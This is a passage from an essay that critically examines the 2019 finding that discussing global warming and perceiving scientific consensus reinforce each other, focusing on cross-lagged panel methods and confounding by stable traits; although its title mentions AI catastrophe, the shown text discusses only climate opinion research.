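# The Feedback Loop Between Talking and Worrying About Climate Change, and What It Implies for Talking About AI Catastrophe

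## Climate talk, climate worry and how surveys measure them

In *Discussing global warming leads to greater acceptance of climate science*, Goldberg, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) reported that Americans who discuss global warming with friends and family come to accept more of climate science, and that this acceptance leads them to discuss global warming more. They called this a "proclimate social feedback loop". If they are right, urging people to talk could be an easy way to spread concern about the climate, and the same advice might carry over to AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or comparable large-scale harm from advanced AI. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they measured and how they inferred cause and effect from two rounds of survey answers.

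### The survey and its questions

The data come from Climate Change in the American Mind, a survey series that climate communication research centers at Yale and George Mason University have run together since 2008. The surveys go out twice a year to a nationally representative sample (Ballew, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2019, *Climate Change in the American Mind*). A typical round reaches a little over a thousand adults, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. Respondents answer online and belong to a standing pool that the polling firm Ipsos recruits through random telephone numbers and postal addresses. Ipsos lends a computer to anyone without internet access.

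To measure climate talk, the researchers ask, "How often do you discuss global warming with your family and friends?" Respondents choose "never", "rarely", "occasionally" or "often", which Goldberg and colleagues scored from 1 to 4. The worry question is "How worried are you about global warming?" and has four answers, from "not at all worried" (1) to "very worried" (4). For perceived scientific consensus, respondents estimate, to the best of their knowledge, "what percentage of climate scientists think that human-caused global warming is happening", from 0 to 100.

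The series also has a coarser question about scientists, with answer choices such as "most scientists think global warming is happening" and "there is a lot of disagreement among scientists." Its results give a very different picture of public knowledge than the percentage estimates do. *Climate Change American Mind November 2019b* (2019) reports that 55% of Americans understood that most scientists think global warming is happening, but only 22% put the agreement on human-caused warming above 90%. Perceived scientific consensus will mean the percentage estimate throughout, because the 2019 analysis uses that measure.

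In the loop, "acceptance of climate science" therefore means a person's estimate of what scientists think. Goldberg and colleagues link this estimate to talk in both directions. Someone could raise their estimate from 60% to 90% and remain unconvinced that the scientists are correct. The researchers measured personal belief in separate questions about whether global warming is happening and whether humans or natural changes mostly cause it.

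The answer "occasionally" in the talk question has no number attached, so one respondent may take it to mean every week and another twice a year. Respondents also do not report who raised the subject or what anyone said about it, so someone who scoffs at climate science every week could truthfully answer "often". The George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication (2023) sorts Americans into six groups by their climate views. In December 2022, 10% of the "Dismissive", the group least likely to think global warming is happening, discussed it at least occasionally. The loop requires conversations from which people learn what scientists think, and a frequency scale cannot distinguish these from other conversations about climate.

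Worry is easier to interpret. Ballew and colleagues class it as an emotional measure of perceived risk, as opposed to a judgement about who will be harmed. Reporting worry is also a mild admission, since a person can be "very worried" on the survey and still sleep well. Psychologists use separate scales to measure climate anxiety, which is distress about climate change, and some of those scales cover trouble functioning in daily life.

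In April 2026, 31% of Americans said they discussed global warming with family and friends at least occasionally, according to that month's round of *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a survey of 1,068 people by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University. Only 4% chose "often", while 34% chose "rarely" and 35% "never". Researchers, including Orr, Borth and colleagues (2025) in *Breaking the climate silence*, call this scarcity of conversation "climate silence". Britain looks similar, though the question was slightly different. In an April 2025 poll cited by Zanin, of the University of Bath, 56% of adults said they rarely or never shared their opinions about climate change.

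In the same April 2026 round, 66% of Americans were at least "somewhat worried" about global warming. Even if all of the 31% who talk about it were also worried, that would leave at least 35% of Americans who worry but seldom or never mention it. Indifference therefore does not explain the silence, and these worried but quiet people are the natural target of any campaign to get conversations going.

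### The gateway belief model

The gateway belief model gave Goldberg and colleagues a reason to expect that changing a person's estimate of scientific agreement would change other things about that person too. *The Gateway Belief Model* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019) describes the process as a chain. First, someone learns how far climate scientists agree, typically from a short statement that 97% of them have concluded that human-caused global warming is happening. The person's own estimate of the agreement then moves toward that figure. This shift leads to smaller shifts in their belief that warming is happening, their belief that humans cause it, and how much they worry. These changes in turn increase their support for public action.

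The estimate is called a "gateway" because most of the influence on the later steps has to pass through it. Van der Linden and colleagues expect the influence to weaken along the way, since a statement about what scientists have concluded bears directly on whether warming is real but only indirectly on what a government ought to do. Any effect on support for policy should therefore be smaller and come mostly through belief and worry.

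An indirect effect is the influence one variable has on another through a third, and statisticians compute it by multiplying the coefficients along the path. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-unit rise in perceived consensus raises worry by 0.3 units, and a one-unit rise in worry raises support for action by 0.4 units. The indirect effect of perceived consensus on support, through worry, is then 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Because each coefficient is usually well below one, indirect effects shrink fast as the path gets longer.

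The gateway belief model does not include conversation. Goldberg and colleagues added it at the start of the chain, as one way people might learn about the consensus, and made the chain a loop by adding an arrow from perceived consensus back to conversation. They left out the model's last step, support for public action, so their version ends with beliefs and worry.

### How to analyse a panel with two waves

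People who worry about global warming talk about it more. In the December 2022 survey, 83% of the "Alarmed", the most worried of the six groups, discussed it at least occasionally, compared with 14% of the "Cautious" and 9% of the "Disengaged". The George Mason center warns that figures like these are correlational and cannot establish causation. The Alarmed group's worry may be a cause of the talking or a result of it.

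A panel study questions the same people more than once, and each round of questions is called a wave. Ipsos's pool of respondents is also called a panel, but from 2008 to the end of 2018 no member took part in more than one regular survey in the series, so comparisons between those surveys compare different people. For the 2019 study, researchers went back to the 1,263 people who had answered in late February and early March of 2015, and 905 of them answered the same questions again about seven months after the first wave.

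The usual way to analyse such data is the cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each of two variables at the later wave from both variables at the earlier wave. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, writes it as a pair of regression equations. Let *C* stand for perceived scientific consensus and *T* for climate talk, with 1 and 2 marking the waves. In words, a person's later estimate of the consensus depends on the earlier estimate, on earlier talk, and on everything else:

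$$C_2 = a_C + s_C\,C_1 + k_C\,T_1 + e_C$$

Later talk likewise depends on earlier talk, on the earlier estimate of the consensus, and on everything else:

$$T_2 = a_T + s_T\,T_1 + k_T\,C_1 + e_T$$

The *a* terms are constants, and the *e* terms are what the equation doesn't explain. The *s* coefficients measure stability, the tendency of people who gave high answers in the first wave to give high answers in the second. The argument over the loop is about the two *k* coefficients, which are the cross-lagged effects. k_C should be positive if talk raises perceived consensus, and k_T should be positive if perceived consensus raises talk. The loop requires both effects, and Goldberg and colleagues found them.

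To see why the earlier value of the outcome belongs in each equation, consider what happens without it. People who talk a lot in March probably already give high estimates of the consensus in March, and estimates are fairly stable, so the same people will give high estimates in October even if no conversation taught anybody anything. Orth, Meier and colleagues (2022), in *Effect Size Guidelines for Cross-Lagged Effects*, describe the resulting link between March talk and October estimates as "a concurrent correlation in disguise". The model strips it out. For variables on a common scale, Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive prospective associations between maternal emotional expressiveness and children’s callous-unemotional traits*, give the cross-lagged effect as a function of three ordinary correlations, which for talk and consensus becomes:

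$$\beta = \frac{r_{T_1C_2} - r_{T_1C_1}\,r_{C_1C_2}}{1 - r_{T_1C_1}^2}$$

In an invented example, earlier talk correlates at 0.28 with the later estimate and at 0.40 with the earlier estimate, and the two estimates correlate at 0.60. The cross-lagged effect is then (0.28 − 0.24) / 0.84, or about 0.05. Most of the 0.28 was carried forward from the correlation between talk and the estimate in the first wave.

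The same point comes out of the first equation with a line of algebra. Subtract the earlier estimate, C₁, from both sides. The left side is now the change in a person's estimate between the waves, and on the right only the stability term is different:

$$C_2 - C_1 = a_C + (s_C - 1)\,C_1 + k_C\,T_1 + e_C$$

The coefficient on talk is unchanged, so k_C can be read as the difference in change between two people who began with the same estimate of the consensus but differed by one step in how often they talked. Researchers mean this when they write that a cross-lagged model "controls for" the earlier score and therefore isolates change.

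They usually report these effects as a standardised coefficient, β, which is the predicted change in the outcome, in standard deviations, for a difference of one standard deviation in the predictor. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. Comparing the two halves of the loop requires a conversion like this, because k_C is in percentage points per step of talk and k_T is in steps of talk per percentage point. *The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model* (2026) gives the formula for β as the raw coefficient multiplied by the standard deviation of the predictor and divided by that of the outcome.

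If β from talk to perceived consensus is 0.10, someone who talks "occasionally" would estimate the consensus about 2.5 percentage points higher at the second wave than someone who talks "rarely" and started from the same estimate. This conversion is rough because the two standard deviations it uses come from different samples. Van der Linden and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points for perceived consensus in a national sample of 6,301 Americans. For talk, the standard deviation is roughly 0.9 of a step when the April 2026 answers are scored from 1 to 4. Orth and colleagues also note that cross-lagged effects tend to grow with the time between waves, reach a peak and then fade, and nobody knows whether seven months is near the peak for climate talk.

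Holding the earlier value constant does not account for other differences between people. Two people who both guessed 70% in March may still differ in their politics, their schooling, the news they follow and the people they spend time with. Any of these could lead one of them both to talk more in March and to raise the estimate by October. Such a variable is called a confounder because it influences both the predictor and the outcome, making them move together even if neither affects the other. Usami concludes that the coefficients in a cross-lagged model are still correlations, but among people with the same earlier score. Sorjonen and colleagues give an example in which a common cause alone produces a cross-lagged β of 0.33 between two variables with no direct effect of one on the other.

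Two positive cross-lagged effects are therefore compatible with several explanations of what happens between survey waves. Goldberg and colleagues hold that talk starts the loop by teaching people how far scientists agree, which changes what they believe and how much they worry, and gives them more reason to talk. Another explanation is that lasting differences between people, such as ideology or interest in politics, could increase both talk and perceived consensus without any loop. A third is that worry comes first, and people who are already uneasy about the climate look for information and bring the subject up, so their talk is largely a result of their concern.

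## The case that talk and acceptance reinforce each other

Goldberg and colleagues favour the explanation that talk starts the loop. Their explanation begins with how little Americans knew and talked about global warming in early 2015. A survey by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, which became the first wave of the study, found that only about one in ten Americans understood that more than 90% of climate scientists think human-caused global warming is happening. About three in four rarely or never discussed global warming with family and friends, and one in four never heard people they knew talk about it. Yet 67% trusted family and friends for information about it, almost as many as trusted climate scientists (70%).

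Going by these figures, many Americans would listen to a friend who brought up climate change. Someone who learns in one conversation that nearly all climate scientists agree then has a specific fact to share in the next.

Silence may sustain itself in a similar way. Matthew Goldberg, the study's lead author, told the Los Angeles Times in *Want to do something about global warming?* (2019) that people stay quiet when they expect others to disagree, and that they are often wrong to expect this. By then 69% of Americans thought climate change was happening, but the average American estimated 54%, and conservative Republicans estimated 48%. People who stay quiet because their estimate is too low give those around them no reason to raise their own. If this is how the silence lasts, a few conversations could have a disproportionately large effect.

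### The evidence for the loop

Of the 1,263 adults in the first wave, 358 did not answer the second. Goldberg and colleagues handled the missing answers with full information maximum likelihood, which fits the model to whatever answers each person gave instead of discarding everyone with a gap. This works well if the people who dropped out changed in the same way as those who stayed and had given similar answers in the first wave. That may not hold here, because someone who was losing interest in the climate could have been more likely to skip a second survey about it, and only the 905 who answered twice could show any change.

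The timing was lucky, because opinion changed that year. The Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University found that the share of Americans who discussed global warming at least occasionally rose from 26% in spring to 35% in autumn. Pope Francis had published an encyclical on the climate that summer.

Climate talk in the first wave predicted perceived scientific consensus in the second (standardised coefficient 0.080, 95% confidence interval 0.029 to 0.131). Perceived consensus in the first wave also predicted later talk (0.100, 0.042 to 0.156). Both intervals exclude zero, so neither result is likely to be due to chance alone. The intervals overlap heavily, so neither direction is clearly stronger. For the Los Angeles Times, Goldberg put the effect of talk at a 2 to 3 percentage point higher estimate of the consensus for each step up the talk scale.

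Among people who gave the same estimate of the consensus in March, those who were already talking more about the climate had higher estimates by the autumn. This effect, the 0.080 coefficient, is hard to explain if talk is only a symptom of knowing about the climate, which would explain only why people who know about the consensus go on to talk more. The study tested a theory that predicted both effects, using a national sample and measurements taken in the right order. Lasting differences between people, such as ideology, could still produce both coefficients, but a sceptic has to argue for that possibility, not just point out that correlation is not causation.

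### Belief and worry lie outside the loop

Goldberg and colleagues estimated a feedback loop between talking about climate change and perceiving a scientific consensus on it. Their analysis also includes paths from both to belief in climate change and worry about it, but the paper reports no paths in the other direction. Its phrase "proclimate social feedback loop" therefore does not mean that talking and worrying drive each other.

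People whose estimate of the consensus rose between the waves also tended to become more worried and more certain that global warming is happening and that humans cause it. People who began to talk more also became more worried, but no more certain of either belief. Earlier talk had indirect effects, through perceived consensus, of 0.015 on the belief that warming is happening, 0.025 on the belief that humans cause it, and 0.018 on worry. Earlier perceived consensus had indirect effects, through talk, of 0.004, 0.003 and 0.007 on the same outcomes.

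Time order supports the arrows between talk and perceived consensus, because an answer given in March cannot result from one given in the autumn. It does not support the arrows that end at belief and worry, because those connect changes that both appear at the second wave. Suppose a woman becomes anxious about the climate during a hot July, reads about it, and learns how far scientists agree. By the autumn, her worry and her estimate of scientific agreement have both risen. Her answers would count as evidence that perceived consensus raises worry, although her worry came first. With a third wave, the researchers could have followed talk in one round to perceived consensus in the next and worry in the one after. With only two, the last link rests on the gateway belief model and whatever experiments support it.

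### Two checks on the indirect effects

Goldberg and colleagues found that the indirect effects beginning with talk were significantly stronger than those beginning with perceived consensus. They took this as a reason to think that getting people to talk is a productive way to start the loop. But each indirect effect is a product of two coefficients, and the first of the two is already known, so simple division recovers the other. For the belief that global warming is happening:

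$$\frac{0.015}{0.080} \approx 0.19 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.004}{0.100} = 0.04$$

The coefficient linking perceived consensus to belief is 0.19, and the one linking talk to belief is 0.04. Talk's coefficient is slightly smaller in the first step (0.080 against 0.100), so the whole difference comes from the last step, where perceived consensus predicts belief almost five times as strongly as talk does. The ratio is about ten for the belief that humans cause warming and about three for worry, but these ratios are rough because the smallest coefficients have only one significant digit.

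What the paper calls the indirect effect of discussion is therefore larger because it ends with perceived consensus. This supports talking about the consensus. But the comparison doesn't show whether a campaigner should begin by urging conversation or by publicising the 97% figure, because it leaves out the simplest route from the figure to belief, in which someone hears it, remembers it and is more convinced. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a rise in a person's estimate lasts until the next wave. The effect of a one-standard-deviation rise through that route is then 0.5 × 0.19, or about 0.09, which is six times the 0.015 for an equivalent rise in talk.

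The confidence intervals are harder to explain. The coefficient from talk to perceived consensus has an interval of 0.029 to 0.131, and the indirect effect, which is that coefficient multiplied by the one from perceived consensus to belief, should have at least roughly the same proportional uncertainty. Even if the second coefficient were exactly 0.19, the indirect effect could range from 0.006 (0.029 × 0.19) to 0.025 (0.131 × 0.19). The published interval is 0.013 to 0.016, about a sixth as wide.

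The table gives the same calculation for all six indirect effects. The estimates and published intervals come from Goldberg and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Path | Indirect effect | Published 95% interval | Implied closing step | Interval from the opening step's uncertainty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk → consensus → belief that warming is happening | 0.015 | 0.013 to 0.016 | 0.19 | 0.005 to 0.025 |
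| Talk → consensus → belief that humans cause it | 0.025 | 0.021 to 0.030 | 0.31 | 0.009 to 0.041 |
| Talk → consensus → worry | 0.018 | 0.013 to 0.023 | 0.23 | 0.007 to 0.029 |
| Consensus → talk → belief that warming is happening | 0.004 | 0.003 to 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.002 to 0.006 |
| Consensus → talk → belief that humans cause it | 0.003 | 0.002 to 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.001 to 0.005 |
| Consensus → talk → worry | 0.007 | 0.001 to 0.012 | 0.07 | 0.003 to 0.011 |

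Five of the six published intervals are narrower than the uncertainty in the first step alone would seem to allow. Errors in the two steps could offset each other, but they would have to cancel almost perfectly to give an interval of 0.013 to 0.016, which would be surprising for coefficients from separate equations. The intervals in the fourth and fifth rows are also puzzling, because both exclude zero even though Goldberg and colleagues state that increases in talk did not lead to increases in either belief. When one step is indistinguishable from zero, the product of the two steps should normally be too.

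According to the note to the paper's only figure, Goldberg and colleagues derived their intervals from 1,000 bootstrap samples. In a bootstrap, researchers repeat the whole analysis on random samples of their own respondents, with repeats allowed, to see how much the results vary. The usual method includes the uncertainty of every step in the interval for the product. If the calculation had treated the first step as exact, the intervals in the second and third rows would be about as wide as published, but the published interval in the first row would still be too narrow. Goldberg and colleagues do not explain the narrow intervals, and the University of Cambridge's repository entry for the paper lists no correction.

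The loop itself depends only on the 0.080 and 0.100 estimates, which have intervals of ordinary width. The narrow intervals matter more for the claim that the effects beginning with talk are stronger. The paper supports that claim with Z statistics of 13.9, 8.8 and 3.0, where Z is the difference divided by its standard error and values above about 2 are conventionally significant. If the opening steps were the only source of uncertainty and the two indirect effects varied independently, the same differences would give Z values of roughly 2.2, 2.7 and 1.8. The effect of talk through consensus is probably still larger than the effect of consensus through talk, but the difference is much less certain than the paper reports.

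### What people say when they talk about the climate

If people learn about the consensus from one another, as proposed, scientific agreement should sometimes come up when they discuss the climate. The 2019 data cannot show whether it does, but participants in a later study reported what they had talked about.

*They Talk about the Weather, but No One Does Anything about It* (Latkin, Dayton and colleagues, 2024) reports a June 2021 survey in which 805 American adults said whether they had talked to a friend or family member about climate change in the past month. The 37% who had were asked to write down whom they had talked to and about what. Of the 298 analysable answers, 24% concerned changes in the weather, such as drought and longer seasons, and another 11% concerned hurricanes, heatwaves and other extremes. People also mentioned recycling and similar personal measures (13%) and harm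 to animals and the environment (7%). Only 5% said they had discussed humans as the cause. The researchers sorted the answers into 19 categories, none of which covers what scientists think or how far they agree.

These were short answers from memory, given by an online sample that was not representative of the country, and about a fifth of them named no particular topic. Someone could easily have mentioned scientists while talking about wildfires and not thought it worth reporting. Still, if people commonly learned about the consensus from climate talk, it is odd that none of the 298 descriptions mentioned it.

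It is also unclear how much people can learn from the average friend. Goldberg told the Los Angeles Times that the most common estimate of scientific agreement was around 50%. A person who guesses 60% and then adopts a friend's guess of 50% has moved away from the truth. The proposal depends on better-informed people doing more of the talking. They probably do, since the most worried Americans talk far more than anyone else, but some conversations push people away from accepting climate change. Of the answers that Latkin and colleagues collected, 6% described climate change as exaggerated, unreal, harmless or a political tool. Among Republicans who had talked about it, the share was 16%.

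Talk about the weather could still make people more worried without teaching them anything about what scientists think. Latkin and colleagues cite a review in which 27 of 32 papers linked people's own reports of unusual weather to their opinions about climate change. Such an effect would fit the 2019 study's finding that people who came to talk more also became more worried, independently of any change in their estimate of the scientific consensus. It fits less well with the finding that they became no surer that warming is happening, because one would expect a conversation about drought to affect that belief first.

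### Trusted messengers

Goldberg and colleagues also argue that the same message persuades better when it comes from a friend or relative. One of those colleagues, Edward Maibach, gives reasons for this in a later white paper with Uppalapati and others, *Harnessing the power of communication and behavior science to enhance society's response* (2022). The paper divides credibility into expertise, honesty and goodwill toward the listener. Most people credit their friends and family with the last two. Conservative Republicans, the hardest group for climate scientists to reach, rate friends and family as their most trusted source on climate change.

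Mendy and Karlsson (2025), in *Coping with an antagonistic climate*, interviewed 30 climate researchers at Swedish institutions, most of whom had met people in their private lives, including relatives, who did not believe in climate change. The researchers had explained the science and vouched for their colleagues, but none could point to an occasion when this had changed someone's mind. By the reasoning above, the conversations with relatives should have been close to the ideal case, because the listener was hearing from an expert and a family member at once. Many of the researchers now avoid the subject to prevent conflict at home.

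When several interviewees defended scientists' honesty, their relatives replied, "well, I don't mean you". The relatives trusted the scientist they knew but still distrusted the profession. This is a problem for the loop because perceived scientific consensus is an opinion about scientists in general, and trusting one scientist evidently doesn't always lead people to trust the rest.

The Swedish interviews are a hard test, though. Firm sceptics make up perhaps 6% to 10% of Swedes, and the interviewers asked about hostile encounters. A relative whose views softened over several years might never have said so. Goldberg and colleagues estimated an average effect across the whole American public, most of whom are neither experts nor committed sceptics. An effect of that size could be real even if the most resistant tenth did not change their minds at all.

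Activists report better results from their conversations. Fine (2022), in *Closing the concern-action gap through relational climate conversations*, surveyed 112 American climate activists and interviewed 67; many took part in both. Half of those surveyed said their conversations had affected other people's mindsets "fairly" or "greatly", and 35% said the same of people's actions. More than a third named conversations as a central reason for their own activism. Three reported that people they had talked to went on to talk to others. This is the kind of effect the loop predicts, and Fine herself makes the comparison.

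But the activists were judging their own success. Nearly three quarters said they talked with people who were already very concerned, while only 11% talked with people who were not concerned. People who are already very concerned may well be persuaded to attend a meeting, but they probably have little left to learn about whether scientists agree. Together with the Swedish interviews, these answers suggest that talking has the most effect on people who are open to the subject and have not thought much about it. Most of the activists in Fine agreed, with 77% saying it was important to engage people who weren't sure what to think.

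### Persuading oneself

The 2019 paper lists "self-persuasion" among its keywords but does not discuss it. In self-persuasion, people come up with the arguments for something themselves instead of hearing them from others. *Quick question or intensive inquiry*, a study of anti-alcohol posters, explains why this should work: people scrutinise their own arguments less than other people's, they don't feel pushed, and they pick the reasons they find most convincing. On this account, a climate conversation should persuade the person explaining more than the person listening.

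Some experimental evidence supports the general idea. *Convince Yourself to Do the Right Thing* (Lemmen, Keizer and colleagues, 2020) compared giving people arguments for a rule with asking them to think of their own. Both raised compliance, but people rated the rule as more important only when they had produced the arguments themselves. The nearest climate equivalent is *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policy by 2.6%. However, the exercise did not involve conversation, and the experiment's various exercises mostly affected people who were not climate sceptics to begin with.

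Self-persuasion could explain why talkative people grow more worried or more committed. It is a poor explanation for the 0.080, because perceived scientific consensus is an estimate of what other people believe. A woman who argues for an hour that the climate needs protecting may become more determined, but she has no better idea what percentage of climate scientists agree with her unless someone told her. She might raise her estimate anyway, without having learned anything, because she feels that something so obvious must be widely accepted.

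Goldberg told the Los Angeles Times that he had only a guess about how perceived consensus might lead people to talk more. He suggested that people find it easier to share a belief they are more certain of than to share their ambivalence. The reasons people give for their silence lend this little support. Among those who had not discussed climate change in the past month, Latkin and colleagues found that just 3% said they did not know enough to discuss it. The most common answer, from 31%, was that it had not come up, and 20% did not see it as an issue they cared or worried about. Only 2% called it too contentious or political, so fear of disagreement does not seem to explain much of the silence either, although people may not always recognise or admit such a fear.

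### The advice to start talking

Goldberg and colleagues concluded from these results that encouraging people to discuss global warming with friends and family "may be a productive way to initiate the social feedback loop". They added that what people discuss plays a key role in changing beliefs. The sizes of the indirect effects support this claim about content better than the first claim.

In the Los Angeles Times, Goldberg turned the conclusion into practical tips. He recommended starting from common ground and connecting the climate to something the other person already cares about, such as health, national security, pollution or, for Christians, the protection of God's creation. He said small talk about record temperatures makes a good opening, partly because it avoids words that put sceptical listeners on their guard. He acknowledged that a conversation could backfire with people strongly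 on the other side, but thought they were a minority. This is sensible advice for having a pleasant conversation about the climate, but it points people toward the weather, which they already talk about, and none of his suggested openings involves mentioning how far scientists agree.

Maibach and colleagues stay closer to what the 2019 analysis found. They advise communicators to use "simple clear messages, repeated often, by a variety of trusted and caring messengers", such as the fact that more than 97% of climate scientists are convinced of human-caused climate change. They would enlist friends and family to pass these messages on. They also cite an advertising study that found that about 80 exposures a month was the best rate for engaging people on climate change. In November 2025, however, only 20% of Americans discussed global warming "a few times a month" or more, according to the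 Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University. Conversation will not supply that much repetition, though a remark from a friend or relative may have more effect than an advertisement.

Fine notes that many organisations and climate communicators now urge their supporters to talk to friends and family, and she cites the 2019 study among the evidence that such conversations work. Time magazine also used the phrase "proclimate social feedback loop" to explain a later study of why people discuss the climate. Many people may be willing to have these conversations. In *The Relationship between Social Norms, Avoidance, Future Orientation, and Willingness to Engage*, 58% of respondents said they would talk to friends about climate change if someone trained them, while only 23% reported having such conversations several times a month or more.

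In the 2019 study, however, respondents decided for themselves how much to discuss global warming, without being trained or asked to. A campaign would have to produce the same change in people who have so far chosen not to talk, and who may differ from the talkers in many other ways.

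## The case that shared causes produce the same pattern

Lasting differences between people, such as ideology or interest in the subject, could make climate talk and perceived scientific consensus correlate in every survey, even if no conversation had changed anyone's estimate of the consensus. Goldberg and colleagues hold earlier answers constant, but this removes only part of these differences, and the rest can look like a feedback loop. The effects of a public event that reached some respondents more than others can also look like one, and a very large event occurred between the two waves of the 2019 study.

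### Two people who both answered 70%

Suppose a woman usually puts the scientific consensus at about 80% and a man usually puts it at about 60%. She often talks about the climate and he rarely does. Neither has thought hard about the percentage, so their answers vary by about ten points from one survey to the next. In March both happen to answer 70%. By October both have returned to their usual answers.

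A researcher with only these two waves sees two people start from the same estimate, then sees the talkative person's estimate rise by ten points and the quiet person's fall by ten. In a cross-lagged model, the 20-point gap counts as an effect of talking, although the talkative person learned nothing from her conversations. One earlier answer is an imperfect measure of what a person usually thinks, and how often she talks provides more information about it. Talking therefore helps predict the October estimate whether or not it influences that estimate.

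Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015) made this objection in general form in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*. They showed that when people differ in lasting ways, the model's terms for earlier scores do not fully account for those differences, so the cross-lagged effects do not describe how a change in one variable follows a change in the other within the same person. A researcher can be wrong about whether an effect exists, which direction is stronger, and even whether the effect is positive or negative. Usami illustrates the last error with exercise. A bout of intense exercise can bring on a heart attack in some people, yet people who exercise routinely have fewer heart attacks.

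To see how large a false effect can be, suppose that talk and perceived consensus don't affect each other. Stable differences between people account for 60% of the variance in each, and these stable parts correlate at 0.5. The other 40% is temporary and comes from guesswork, mood or a recent headline. It fades before the next wave, and the temporary parts of the two variables are unrelated.

Each variable then correlates with itself across the two waves at 0.60. Talk and consensus correlate at 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 within a wave, and also at 0.30 between waves, because only the stable parts connect them and those are the same in October as in March. Putting these three numbers into the formula for the cross-lagged effect gives

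$$\beta = \frac{0.30 - 0.30 \times 0.60}{1 - 0.30^2} = \frac{0.12}{0.91} \approx 0.13$$

The same calculation applies in the other direction, so it gives a loop of two positive effects, each larger than the corresponding effect Goldberg and colleagues reported.

The 60% figure is invented, but the result does not depend much on it. The table shows the false effect for other stable shares, with the stable parts still correlated at 0.5. It also shows how correlated the stable parts would have to be to produce a false effect of 0.08, the size of the published effect of talk on perceived consensus.

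| Share of variance that is stable | False cross-lagged effect when the stable parts correlate at 0.5 | Correlation between the stable parts that gives 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.06 | 0.62 |

The false effect disappears when people's answers have no stable component, because nothing confounds the estimate, and when their answers are entirely stable, because one earlier answer captures the stable component perfectly. It is largest between these extremes, where most survey answers about politics and society presumably fall.

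A small change to the example reproduces both published coefficients. Write *c* for the correlation between talk and consensus, and *s* for the stable share of each. Then

$$\beta_{T \to C} = \frac{c\,(1 - s_C)}{1 - c^2} \qquad\qquad \beta_{C \to T} = \frac{c\,(1 - s_T)}{1 - c^2}$$

With *c* = 0.236 and stable shares of 60% for talk and 68% for perceived consensus, the two effects come to 0.080 and 0.100. To produce these effects, the stable parts need to correlate at only 0.37. The formulas show that when there is no real effect, the less stable outcome has the larger coefficient, so comparing the coefficients can't establish which variable drives the other.

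### How strong a shared cause would have to be

If a single cause produces the modest correlation of 0.37 between the stable parts of people's answers about talk and their estimates of the consensus, it must correlate at about 0.61 with each stable part, since 0.61 × 0.61 is about 0.37. General ideology looks too weak to be that cause. *Ideological underpinnings of climate change beliefs* (Milfont, Sibley and Osborne, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 53 samples in which two standard measures of conservative attitudes correlated with environmentalism at −0.26 and −0.29. A cause that correlated at 0.3 with both the answers and the estimates would give their stable parts a correlation of only about 0.15, even after allowing for the temporary part of the responses.

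American party politics may divide people on the climate more sharply than these scales do, and several weak causes can add up. But interest in climate change itself is a more likely shared cause. Someone who finds the subject absorbing will talk about it and will also have read that scientists agree. Such an interest could plausibly last for years and correlate at 0.6 with both. A better analysis would need to include this lasting interest, which is harder to measure than party or education because those are standard survey questions.

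Stable differences can also distort a real effect. *The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model* gives a general formula for what the ordinary cross-lagged model will show, on average, when people also differ in lasting ways:

$$B = (\Omega + F K)(\Omega + K)^{-1}$$

Here *B* holds the coefficients that the ordinary model gives, Ω holds the variances and covariance of the stable parts, *K* holds those of the temporary parts at the earlier wave, and *F* holds the true effects within a person. Setting *F* to zero gives the 0.13 above. If the true effect is the same in both directions and equals *f*, the example reduces to

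$$\beta = \frac{0.12 + 0.4f}{0.91}$$

If talking more than usual lowers a person's next estimate, with *f* = −0.1, the ordinary model still gives a positive effect of about 0.09. If talking has a strong positive effect of 0.3, the model gives 0.26, which is too low. So a coefficient of 0.08 or 0.10 is compatible with a small positive effect, no effect, or a small negative effect. Stable differences do not always make the loop look stronger than it is, but they probably do for effects as small as the published ones.

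### How often the model finds effects

A worked example shows that a false loop is possible, and Lucas (2023) argued in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* that one is likely. He simulated data in which he knew whether one variable affected the other, and found that under realistic assumptions the model is very likely to detect effects that do not exist and can also underestimate real ones.

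Simulations depend on what their designer considers realistic, so a test on real answers is more persuasive. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* fitted the cross-lagged model to randomly chosen pairs of variables from a large longitudinal study, using only pairs that correlated between 0.20 and 0.70 when measured at the same time. It found significant effects in 98% of the pairs. Fewer effects were significant in models that allow for stable traits or for passing states.

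The variables in some of the pairs surely do influence each other, so the 98% are not all false alarms. Even trivial effects reach significance in a large study, but these were not trivial by the usual standards, since the median effect among the random pairs was larger than the median in the published literature. Orth and colleagues put a medium-sized cross-lagged effect at 0.07, so the 0.08 and 0.10 from the climate study look ordinary. If almost any two moderately correlated variables give significant effects, finding them for talk and consensus is weak evidence that the two influence each other. Finding effects in both directions, as a loop requires, adds little, since shared stable differences produce both at once.

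A recent example from climate psychology is a study by Dong and colleagues (2026), who fitted a network version of the cross-lagged model to several components of climate change awareness. They concluded that some components reinforced each other over time, and that a primary driver was attitude, meaning a sense of responsibility and a willingness to make a positive difference. In a comment on the study, *Questionable prospective associations between components of climate change awareness*, other researchers fitted alternative models to the same data. Some associations were positive in one model and negative in another, and the results averaged across models were mostly not significant. The critics concluded that the original findings may have been spurious. Those findings resemble the proclimate social feedback loop in that both claim climate attitudes strengthen each other and both rest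 on the same kind of coefficient.

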